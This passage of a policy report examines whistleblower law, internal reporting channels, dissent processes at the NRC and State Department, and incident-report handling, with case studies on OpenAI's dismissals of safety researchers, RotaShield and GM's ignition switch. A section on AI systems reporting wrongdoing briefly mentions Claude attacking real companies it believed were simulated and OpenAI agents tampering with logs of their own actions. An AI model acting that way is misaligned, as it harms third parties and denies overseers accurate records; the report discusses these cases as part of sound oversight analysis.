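SB 53 also has its own whistleblower protections, which apply even when no law has been broken. A person needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A model's help with biological weapons could meet that test. But the law protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The draft that LawAI analysed would also have protected contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower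 Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law would not protect a contractor who ran the same tests as a covered employee, or a sales employee who overheard them.

The law also restricts who may receive the disclosure. Covered employees may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include Cal OES, which collects the incident reports.

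The European Union's whistleblower directive covers a much wider group, including contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers. It protects reports of breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 these have included breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a bioweapons danger might be a breach. The contractor would only need reasonable grounds to think so. Protection is less certain if the developer uses the model only for research, because the Act may not cover it. A contractor who works entirely in California might not be able to use the directive at all.

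Insiders can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously through the EU AI Office's online tool. The office opened the tool before legal protections for AI whistleblowers took effect, so early users had to rely mainly on anonymity. Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, which addresses the fear that nobody will act.

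In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill in July 2026, would come closest to solving the contractor's problem. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would protect reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A whistleblower who won a case could get their job back, with double back pay and compensation.

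Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to a phrase that ties this protection to the company's "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. The contractor would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. If the developer had added a ban on making weapons to its terms of use, its lawyers could argue that this was an appropriate response.

| Law | Does it cover the contractor? | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Likely result |
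|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No, unless a court finds that the contractor was an employee | No | No protection |
| SB 53 | No | Yes, if it is a catastrophic risk | No protection |
| EU directive | Yes, for work within its reach | No, but ignoring the danger may breach the AI Act | Probably protected in the EU |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Probably protected, if enacted |

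If the tester instead works for an outside evaluator such as METR, Gitau and colleagues find that the federal bill would not protect the tester against the developer, which is neither the tester's employer nor client. They propose covering anyone whom a developer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information.

Narrow definitions of who is protected have caused trouble before. A 2002 law protects employees of public companies who report shareholder fraud. Two senators who wrote that provision complained that officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary. Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court extended it to contractors' employees. Legislators writing AI whistleblower laws could avoid similar years of litigation by including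 evaluators from the start.

### What whistleblowing achieves

The best-known evidence comes from corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. Ganz and Koch, citing a law review article, report that whistleblowers in other industries surface 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The share depends on which frauds researchers count and whom they credit, and neither figure includes frauds that nobody discovered.

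Dyck and colleagues also found signs that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. But employees had good reason to want compensation. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

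In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied internal reports using data from a large provider of company hotlines. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, so a high number of reports is not a sign of a bad company. Managers may have fixed problems before they grew, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, much as Edmondson's better-led hospital units reported more errors.

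An AI regulator can draw on these studies only cautiously, because fraud has victims and losses that can be counted, whereas an AI employee may be reporting a danger that has not harmed anyone and may never.

### What the companies offer

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and present reports and responses to officers and directors every quarter. They must also notify covered employees of their rights.

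OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, and had expanded it from three pages to 13 by January 2026. AIWI had reviewed the first version with outside experts and sent OpenAI its criticisms. The new version wholly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, although OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. The policy now treats AI safety as a separate category of concern. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it checks on the person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

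AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly commit the company to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide both even though the policy doesn't mention them. AIWI also could not tell how independent the compliance team was from the company's lawyers and executives. The policy had no appeals process and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, so an employee with a complaint about the chief executive could reasonably decide not to use it.

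Even so, AIWI considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. Anthropic had published a narrower one about breaches of its safety framework, and xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none. AIWI's later *AI labs' internal channels* compares what seven companies had disclosed about their channels and reports wide differences in scope, protection from retaliation and independence of review. These reviews cover only what companies have written down, so they cannot show how many employees used a channel or what happened to them.

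### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR.

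OpenAI has said publicly that an investigation found the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes nothing more specific from the company, but quotes a post denying that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

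The researchers give a different account, partly in posts on X and partly in Korbak, Wang and Balesni's open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way Korbak communicated with METR, stated orally and without details | Talking to METR was part of the job |
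| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details and kept managers informed |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had granted access for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked; Wang opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Press reports add a possible reason for OpenAI's suspicions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The three say they shared no confidential information outside the company and deny being the source of an article in The Information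 about the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes the researchers mishandled, who received it or which written rule this broke. Disappearing messages could hide a leak or be an ordinary precaution against hackers, and they delete the record that might have shown which. The researchers have not proved that the stated reasons were a pretext. House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

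The two sides also disagree about how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing its policies for the investigation in real time. Both could be true, because a general ban on sharing sensitive information can be clear and still leave an employee unsure what to tell an evaluator the company has invited to investigate.

Whistleblower law might not help the researchers even if their account is accurate. They describe doing their jobs, and Ganz and Koch warn that employers can argue that speech made as part of a job is not whistleblowing. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among those who may receive a protected disclosure. California presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, but the researchers would first have to show that what they did was protected.

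The letter warns that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this, but it is plausible whatever the true reason for the dismissals, because employees who don't know which conduct led to them will tend to avoid anything similar, including legitimate conversations with evaluators.

### Speaking to an outside evaluator

On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. With that access, evaluators would talk to staff constantly. If the company could later treat any of those conversations as a breach, careful employees would say as little as possible, and the evaluators would lose much of the benefit of their access.

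In a letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Neither the letter nor the memo contains the rules, which would need to settle several practical points.

Before an evaluation starts, the developer and the evaluator could name the people who may talk to each other and sort information into three groups. Staff could freely discuss the incident or model under review. They would need permission to discuss the design of other unreleased models, and a named person would have to answer each request within a day. They could never share model weights or passwords. An employee who followed these rules would not have to prove later that a particular conversation was allowed.

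Conversations between employees and evaluators also need a record, which personal phones do not reliably provide. If staff used a designated messaging system, an employee accused of leaking could point to what they had written. But if the company could read the messages, it could punish staff for what they told the evaluator. An independent custodian could keep the messages encrypted and open them only if there was a dispute. Managers should not be present at interviews.

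People who exchange hundreds of messages will still make mistakes. The company could agree not to dismiss anyone for an honest mistake that they report promptly, as the FAA waives penalties for pilots who report inadvertent violations. In other cases, it could give written reasons for a dismissal and let someone outside the management chain review them before the dismissal takes effect. The company could still suspend an employee's access at once if it feared that they were stealing secrets.

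Private rules like these depend on the company's goodwill. A legislature could give them legal force by adding approved evaluators to the list of people who may receive protected disclosures. The evaluator's staff would also need protection. Gitau and colleagues suggest applying the ban on retaliation to any organisation whose contract lets it influence a tester's work. This would bar a developer from pressuring an evaluator to remove an inconvenient researcher.

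### Where should a report go?

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Use to the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hotline | Reaches the people who can fix the problem fastest | The company investigates itself | Little, unless it reaches directors who did not know of the danger |
| Regulator | Independent, and may be able to demand records | May lack expertise, or the power to act if no law is broken | Considerable, if the regulator can act |
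| Independent intermediary | Can help a person judge a concern before reporting it | Cannot order anyone to do anything | Useful before deciding whether to report |
| Rewards | Offset lost income | Usually depend on a fine, and may attract weak claims | None, because nobody will pay a fine |

Employees should probably raise most concerns inside the company first, because a colleague can check the evidence without exposing secrets. But the law should not require this. AIWI cites the National Whistleblower Center's advice that insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, whose duty is to the company. Some laws also fail to protect people who report only internally. In *Digital Realty*, the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover employees who report securities violations only to their employer.

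LawAI favours a designated government office or hotline for AI risks. People would know where to report, and the office could learn to handle secrets safely. It would also need staff who can tell a dangerous result from a badly designed test. Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives such reports to have technical experts available. Without them, the office might leave the contractor's bioweapons finding unread among less serious complaints.

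An intermediary can help an employee who is unsure whether a problem is serious. Through AIWI's Third Opinion service, insiders can anonymously question independent experts, whom they help choose, without revealing confidential information. An employee might ask whether a certain kind of test result would normally delay a release. However, the quality of the experts' answer depends on the employee's description, which may have to omit the most important detail.

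Rewards look less promising for AI than the healthcare figures suggest. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in large cases. At the top rate, a whistleblower would receive $300,000 from SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. That is about one year's equity for the typical Anthropic engineer, and few people would risk a career for it. Europe's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover could support much larger rewards, but there is no fine if a company creates a danger without breaking the law. To reward reports of such dangers, a legislature would have to pay from a separate fund and decide what each report was worth.

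Which dangers the law covers matters as much as who receives the report. Under SB 53, an employee who wants to report a danger has to consider whether it could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and whether it would do so in one of the ways the law lists. An employee who reports that a model helps terrorists build conventional explosives might have no protection. LawAI gave that example in its analysis of an earlier draft, but Ganz and Koch confirm that the final law still specifies particular pathways. Illinois, by contrast, protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety.

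Ganz and Koch recommend protecting anyone who reasonably believes their report is true, meaning that a person with similar expertise would believe it in the same circumstances. If this standard applied to reports of serious danger, employees would be making the kind of judgement they are qualified to make. A biologist can tell whether a model's instructions would work, but may not know whether the result would injure 40 people or 60. If the standard also covered contractors and evaluators, it would protect the tester in the example whether or not the developer had broken a law.

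### Leaks, false reports and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to worry about a broad right to disclose. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could get a rival's secrets by hiring its employees. Publishing details of a model's dangerous abilities could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce them.

Limiting who may receive the information would address most of the risk to trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Legislators could extend the same immunity to reports of serious danger. A contractor could then give officials test results, but would still be liable for sending them to a competitor or posting them online. Such reports seldom need to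 include model weights or training methods, and the receiving office could refuse to accept them.

Whether to protect disclosure to the public is harder to settle. Gitau and colleagues would protect it when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. In their own guide from the same month, Ganz and Koch, who co-wrote the paper with Gitau, advised against this protection because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Their caution seems right for technical details of a dangerous ability, but less convincing for a bare statement that a company ignored a warning, which would not help anyone make a bioweapon.

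Some reports will be wrong. A reasonable-belief standard protects employees who make honest mistakes but not those who invent claims, and a mistaken confidential report takes up some staff time but doesn't damage the company's reputation. Employers also worry that a poor performer could file a report to avoid dismissal. Under the test that Ganz and Koch recommend, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. A company that keeps few records of poor performance may fail to meet this demanding standard even when it is telling the truth.

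### Should AI systems report wrongdoing?

AI agents increasingly read company emails, run tests and write code, so they may come across evidence that no employee has noticed. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should be able to report wrongdoing by the companies that make them. They discuss WhistleBench, a set of tests that Agrawal and others built earlier to measure how likely language models are to pass on information without a user's instruction.

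Slavkovik and colleagues propose letting a model report only through authorised channels, rather than contact the police or journalists whenever it sees fit. Its report would go first to the company's compliance office, and would reach an independent auditor or regulator only if the matter was urgent or the compliance office had failed to deal with it. Before treating the report as protected, the system would check that the model had legitimate access to the information and that reliable evidence did not contradict the claim. The report would carry a pseudonym, and only designated investigators could look up the model's identity. The researchers treat reports about users as a separate question of privacy, and favour very strong protection for people in their homes.

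Reporting by AI agents is attractive because an agent can read far more than any employee and has no equity or visa to lose. But developers have little incentive to build such a feature, and it would create a new way to steal information. Someone could plant false documents to provoke a report. An agent could also mistake a test for reality and report an invented crime to a real regulator. In Anthropic's July incidents, Claude made the opposite mistake and attacked real companies that it had been told were part of a simulation.

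A developer also controls the training of its own models and could make them less likely to report the developer. OpenAI's agents tampered with the logs of their own actions, so an overseer cannot assume that a model would report its own misconduct either. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is closer to auditing than to whistleblowing, because current systems are not designed to recognise when their own actions might be illegal. For now, it seems safest to let a model flag problems only to a human investigator inside the company, and to let an outside auditor check what happened to each flag.

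## How can an oversight body hear dissent from its own staff and advisers?

A warning that reaches an oversight body may still not reach the person who decides. The director of a testing institute reads a page or two about work that took a team weeks, and each summary on the way up leaves out more, as also happens between a company and its overseer. In 1986 the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets at first recommended in writing against launching Challenger in cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the explosion found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about that recommendation.

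Staff also keep quiet because they can guess what their superiors want to hear. *Stifling Dissent*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes a 2009 review of the New York Federal Reserve. The review found that before the financial crisis, some of the bank's employees "saw issues but did not respond" and were afraid to contradict superiors.

Early agreement in a meeting can have the same effect. If the most senior person speaks first and two others agree, a fourth may assume their doubt is mistaken, even though one of the two who agreed shares it. The minutes then record a unanimous view that nobody tested. In *The State Department Dissent Channel*, Berndt and Holzer advise leaders to ask for their team's views before giving their own.

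That advice depends on the leader. A dissent channel is a formal route for putting disagreement on record and getting an answer. It is meant to work even under a leader who would rather not hear the disagreement. POGO distinguishes channels that only make sure leaders see a disagreement from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process

The NRC created its Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) programme in 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island meltdown. It investigates disagreements with positions the agency has already adopted. A separate "non-concurrence" process handles objections to drafts. A directive from the NRC (2023) set out these steps:

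1. **Filing.** Any employee or contractor may file, except commissioners and certain confidential or policy-making appointees. They normally try to settle the matter informally first. The form asks for the position they dispute, their reasons, the likely consequences and an alternative. A manager can file for someone who wants to stay unnamed.
2. **Screening.** Within 10 business days, a programme manager decides whether the case qualifies. The manager may also try to broker a quick agreement.
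3. **Review.** A panel, usually of three, includes someone from the filer's list of suggested members, if there is one. The chair cannot be the filer's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the filer and aims to report within 75 business days.
4. **Decision.** The head of the office that took the disputed position normally decides within 30 business days and explains the decision in writing. The panel's advice is not binding.
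5. **Appeal.** Employees, but not contractors, have 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The target for an answer is 77 business days.
6. **Publication.** The filer can ask the agency to release the case file, and managers decide what to redact. The agency keeps the file for 30 years.

The fourth step is the weakest because the head of an office rules on that office's own position. The appeal partly makes up for this.

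The NRC used to aim for a decision within 135 business days and did not always meet that target. In March 2026 it cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). A new screening tool ranks each case by its importance to safety, and reviewers set aside their other work until they finish. The agency had piloted the faster approach on only two cases, both non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average. Those two cases are weak evidence of how well the approach will work in a difficult technical dispute.

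### Do NRC staff use and trust it?

Few people file DPOs. The NRC (2014) counted 28 in about ten years. It surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had improved the final decision. The survey excluded filers who had left the agency, including any who left because of how it treated them.

Panels sometimes side with the filer, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes two such cases. One panel upheld a complaint that the NRC had improperly dismissed safety concerns at the Columbia Generating Station. The other found that the agency had penalised the Cooper plant in Nebraska without justification. A dissent channel can therefore correct a regulator that is too strict as well as one that is too lenient.

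Wider surveys show that trust has grown but many staff still have doubts. An internal study in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) reports that 77% of staff thought it was safe to speak up in 2015, compared with 45% in 1998. About 62% were willing to use the DPO or non-concurrence process. Of the roughly 15% who were not, 82% feared negative consequences. About a third of all staff believed that using the processes harmed a career, and about half did not know whether it did.

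Some staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said that filing non-concurrences, or formal disagreements, had harmed them. In a survey of people who had filed one, 75% reported poor performance reviews afterwards and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The NRC's inspector general had confirmed that several filers' ratings fell in their next review, but could not establish that the dissent was the cause.

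There is less evidence on DPO filers. The NRC blacked out their answers before releasing its study, but *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) published them from a leaked copy. Everyone who responded in 2016 reported a negative consequence, though Lochbaum acknowledges that there may have been only one respondent.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

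The State Department recognised its officers' right to dissent in 1971, during the Vietnam War, and formally created the Dissent Channel the following year. Diplomats who disagree with a foreign policy can send a message to the Policy Planning Staff, an office that advises the Secretary of State. The office circulates the message to a small group of senior officials. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the office has two working days to acknowledge the message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply.

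The 1998 text of the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* bans reprisals against people who use the channel. Anyone who retaliates, or who reveals a message or its author to unauthorised people, faces discipline. The department does not convene a panel to decide who is right.

US diplomats sent an average of almost nine messages a year through the State Department's Dissent Channel between 1972 and 2017, peaking at 33 in 1977. Their effect is hard to judge because the department does not publish them. From the few that are public, the Congressional Research Service concludes that they may rarely affect policy. Elizabeth Shackelford, a former diplomat, wrote that it would be more accurate to picture the channel as a shredder. Berndt and Holzer argue that messages have prompted policy reviews and changed how leaders thought about a problem years later. Both worked at the department and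 Holzer had overseen the channel, so they had seen more evidence but also had a stake in the answer.

The duty to reply is still worth having because it forces someone senior to read the objection and write down why the policy should stand. An investigator can later compare those reasons with what happened.

### Can an institution appoint its own dissenter?

If real dissent is rare and risky, a manager might ask someone to argue the other side. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this approach with colleagues in two studies published in 2001.

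In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, small groups discussed a problem with one member who disagreed. In some groups the dissenter was sincere, and in others the group knew the dissenter had been assigned to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissenters prompted more and better solutions from the rest of the group than any of three versions of the devil's advocate, including one whom the group knew to hold the assigned view anyway. In the companion study, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed, while sincere dissent led people to consider both sides.

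A likely reason is that a devil's advocate will stop when the exercise ends, so nobody has to persuade them. The group can listen politely and feel that it has considered the alternative. However, the researchers studied short laboratory discussions and measured people's thinking, not whether an institution made safer decisions.

The findings matter more when a red team has to challenge a judgement, such as whether test results justify a release, than when it attacks a model's safeguards, because a working attack is convincing no matter who carried it out. To have a judgement challenged, an institute should look for people who already doubt it and let them choose which parts to challenge. It should not treat an assigned critique as proof that nobody on the staff disagrees.

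### Dissent in AI oversight bodies

The EU AI Act gives outside advisers a formal way to raise an alarm. Under Article 90, its Scientific Panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's most capable class. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to demand documents or evaluate the model.

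Under Article 90, the Commission "may" act on an alert, but it does not have to act or tell the panel why it has not. A duty to reply within a fixed time, like the State Department's, would get the panel an answer and still leave the decision to officials. Only the panel as a body can issue an alert, so an expert who is alone in suspecting a danger must first persuade colleagues.

Recording minority views would help in that situation. EU law requires the European Medicines Agency's scientific committees to seek consensus and, if they fail, to set out the majority position and the divergent ones, with the grounds for each. The US State Department requires staff to set out unresolved differences between offices in a separate or split memorandum when a proposal goes to a senior officer. A minister who learns that AI advisers split nine to four, and why, can ask better questions than one who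 receives only an agreed paragraph. But a developer could quote the four dissenters to resist a restriction that the other nine supported.

Company boards and safety committees need to hear dissent before a launch. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring had no assurance that directors would learn of their warning. California requires quarterly reports to directors on anonymous concerns, but these could arrive weeks after a release. A company could instead require every launch proposal to include unresolved objections from safety staff, in their own words. The NRC has a similar rule for papers that go to its commissioners.

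Directors who overrule an objection should also have to explain why. In an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) found that managers at the US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre must write a memo giving their reasons when they decide against a recommendation.

### One evaluator disagrees

Suppose a government institute gives a new model 50 hacking tasks, and the model completes four, or 8%. The institute's threshold for concern is 20%, so the team drafts a finding that the model is safe to release. One evaluator notices that 12 of the failed runs ended because time ran out while the model was still making progress. If the model had completed all 12 with more time, its success rate would have been 32%.

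| Stage | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| Team meeting | The team leader notes the point and keeps the finding | The same, but the evaluator files a two-page objection |
| Technical report | A footnote mentions the time limit | The report gives the range of 8% to 32% and explains the dispute |
| Director's summary | "8%, well below the threshold" | The objection goes to the director in full, and three reviewers examine it |
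| Next five working days | The institute prepares its announcement | The reviewers rerun the 12 tasks with more time, and the model completes seven |
| Result | The institute reports that the model is safe to release | The score is now 11 out of 50, or 22%, and the institute withdraws the finding |

If the model had completed only two of the 12, its score would have been 12%. The original finding would not have changed, but it would have had better evidence behind it after a delay of a few days.

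The example works only if the channel is open while the finding is still a draft and the reviewers act quickly. The NRC's old 135-day target would have been too slow, and even its new limit of 21 business days, about 29 calendar days, would take up nearly all of the 30 days that the American voluntary framework allows before release to trusted partners. An AI institute needs a faster route for disputes that could affect a launch, and the authority to call its finding provisional until the review ends.

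### Delay, grudges, leaks and polite neglect

Formal reviews can delay decisions, but most disagreements never need one. NRC staff use the DPO and non-concurrence processes about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. Harrison found broad support among interviewees for keeping entry open and matching the effort to the importance of the issue. An AI oversight body could let a minor decision go ahead with the objection attached, and pause only when the dissenter identifies a serious risk that would be hard to reverse.

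Some employees may use a dissent channel to pursue a personal dispute. The NRC sends grievances and misconduct allegations elsewhere, and refuses to reopen an old issue without significant new information. It also tells reviewers to disregard the filer's possible motives, which is sensible because a resentful employee can still be right about a test. Some complaints will be both personal and technical. For example, an evaluator who objects to losing half their team may also be pointing out that nobody has time to check the results, and that concern deserves a technical answer.

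In 1970, before the Dissent Channel existed, more than 50 Foreign Service officers signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia. The letter reached the press and President Nixon demanded their dismissal, but they kept their jobs. Berndt and Holzer argue that confidentiality lets diplomats write candidly and that leaks turn dissent into a political weapon. But complete secrecy prevents a legislature from seeing when an agency ignores its experts. An AI institute could keep the details of a dangerous capability confidential and still publish how many objections it received, how quickly it answered them and how many changed a finding.

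The hardest objection to answer is that a dissent channel can collect criticism without changing anything. Employees put their doubts in writing, managers thank them, and the institution can say that it listened. The NRC's staff and managers largely agreed that the agency would keep its processes even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That is a reasonable way to treat employees, but an oversight body also needs its channel to catch mistakes. The number of filings is a poor measure of this because, as Harrison notes, it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. A better check is to have someone outside the management chain review a sample of rejected objections a year later, using any new evidence, and report to the board or legislature on how many were right.

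People who use a dissent channel also need protection from reprisals, and the law may not provide it. The US Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, told POGO that it was "untested" whether the law covers them. An AI oversight body could write its own ban on reprisals and have an outsider compare dissenters' ratings and promotions with those of similar colleagues. If only a few people file dissents each year, the comparison would take a long time to reveal a pattern, so the outsider should also review each case where a dissenter's rating fell.

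## How do reports become decisions and lessons?

An oversight body has to work out what a warning means and act on it, whether the warning comes from a developer, an employee or a dissenting evaluator. This usually takes seven steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

| Step | What the oversight body does | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Confirms receipt and gives the report a number | The reporter hears nothing and sends no further details |
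| Triage | Decides how urgent the report is and who should handle it | A hurried screener sets aside a serious case |
| Request for facts | Asks for missing details | Nobody asks, so a vague report stays vague |
| Comparison | Looks for similar reports | Staff file the same fault under different headings |
| Investigation | Tests possible causes | The person handling the case leaves and nobody takes over |
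| Action | Issues a warning, orders a change or revises a rule | Officials wait for proof while the harm continues |
| Reply | Tells the reporter, and others at risk, what it found | The lesson stays inside the office |

California's SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, sets no deadline for reviewing developers' reports and lets Cal OES choose whether to review reports from the public. It does not require anyone to acknowledge, investigate or reply to a report. The Frontier Model Forum warns governments not to assume that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

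### Fifteen reports about a vaccine

In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 others had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment of bowel folds into another. The difference was not statistically significant, but the vaccine's label mentioned the condition and asked doctors to report any cases.

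Those reports went to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which the Food and Drug Administration runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, the system had received ten reports by June 2, 1999, compared with four for all other vaccines in the previous eight years. Most of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. CDC requested data from a safety study at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian healthcare provider, and began two larger studies.

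By July 7 there were 15 reports. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* explains why that number alone proved little. Infants develop the condition without a vaccine at a rate of about 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year. Doctors had given an estimated 1.5 million doses, so CDC expected 14 to 16 cases within a week of a dose by chance alone, and it had reports of only 11. However, doctors do not report every case. If they had reported half, as CDC later estimated, the true number would have been about 22.

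The early data from Kaiser and from Minnesota also suggested a higher risk, but both rested on a handful of cases. CDC still recommended postponing vaccination on July 16. All three weak sources pointed to a higher risk, more data would arrive within months, and waiting would do little harm because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. The larger studies then found that infants were 30 to 37 times more likely to develop the obstruction three to seven days after their first dose. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* gives a final estimate of one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

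### Eleven years of reports about an ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position, shutting down the engine and disabling the airbags. The recall eventually covered 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, and investigators linked the defect to more than 110 deaths. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, had held relevant data since 2003.

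The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) counted 9,266 consumer complaints about the recalled models before the recall. Many were vague or concerned other faults, but some described the defect exactly. In June 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt wrote to NHTSA that a knee knocking against the keychain could switch off the car, and called this "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one."

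NHTSA had difficulty connecting these reports because they were scattered across categories. GM filed one employee's account of the fault under "Engine and Engine Cooling", another under "Electrical" and a related service bulletin under "Steering". NHTSA's own contractors filed a driver's complaint under headlights.

In 2007 NHTSA received a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash, which identified the ignition switch as a likely reason the airbags had not inflated. Two employees reviewed the file, and neither noted the link. That November, the agency considered a proposal to investigate airbag failures in the Cobalt and another GM model, but turned it down without recording why. According to PBS's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says*, the agency relied on a "generalized trend analysis" in which the GM cars did not stand out from similar vehicles. The employee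 responsible for monitoring the issue left in 2008, and nobody took over. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) concluded that NHTSA had ample information to identify a potential defect by 2007, almost seven years before the recall.

NHTSA had a harder task than CDC. A car may have more than 15,000 components, and this defect looked like two separate problems, stalling engines and failed airbags. CDC was watching for one rare condition that usually appeared within days.

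But CDC also had an estimate of how many cases to expect if the vaccine was harmless. NHTSA had no such baseline for its statistical tests, so it could not distinguish a real trend from random variation. CDC could also check its suspicion against Kaiser's records, because regulators had made the study a condition of the vaccine's licence. An AI oversight body could prepare by collecting usage figures and agreeing on access to developers' logs before it needs them.

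### Who reads the reports?

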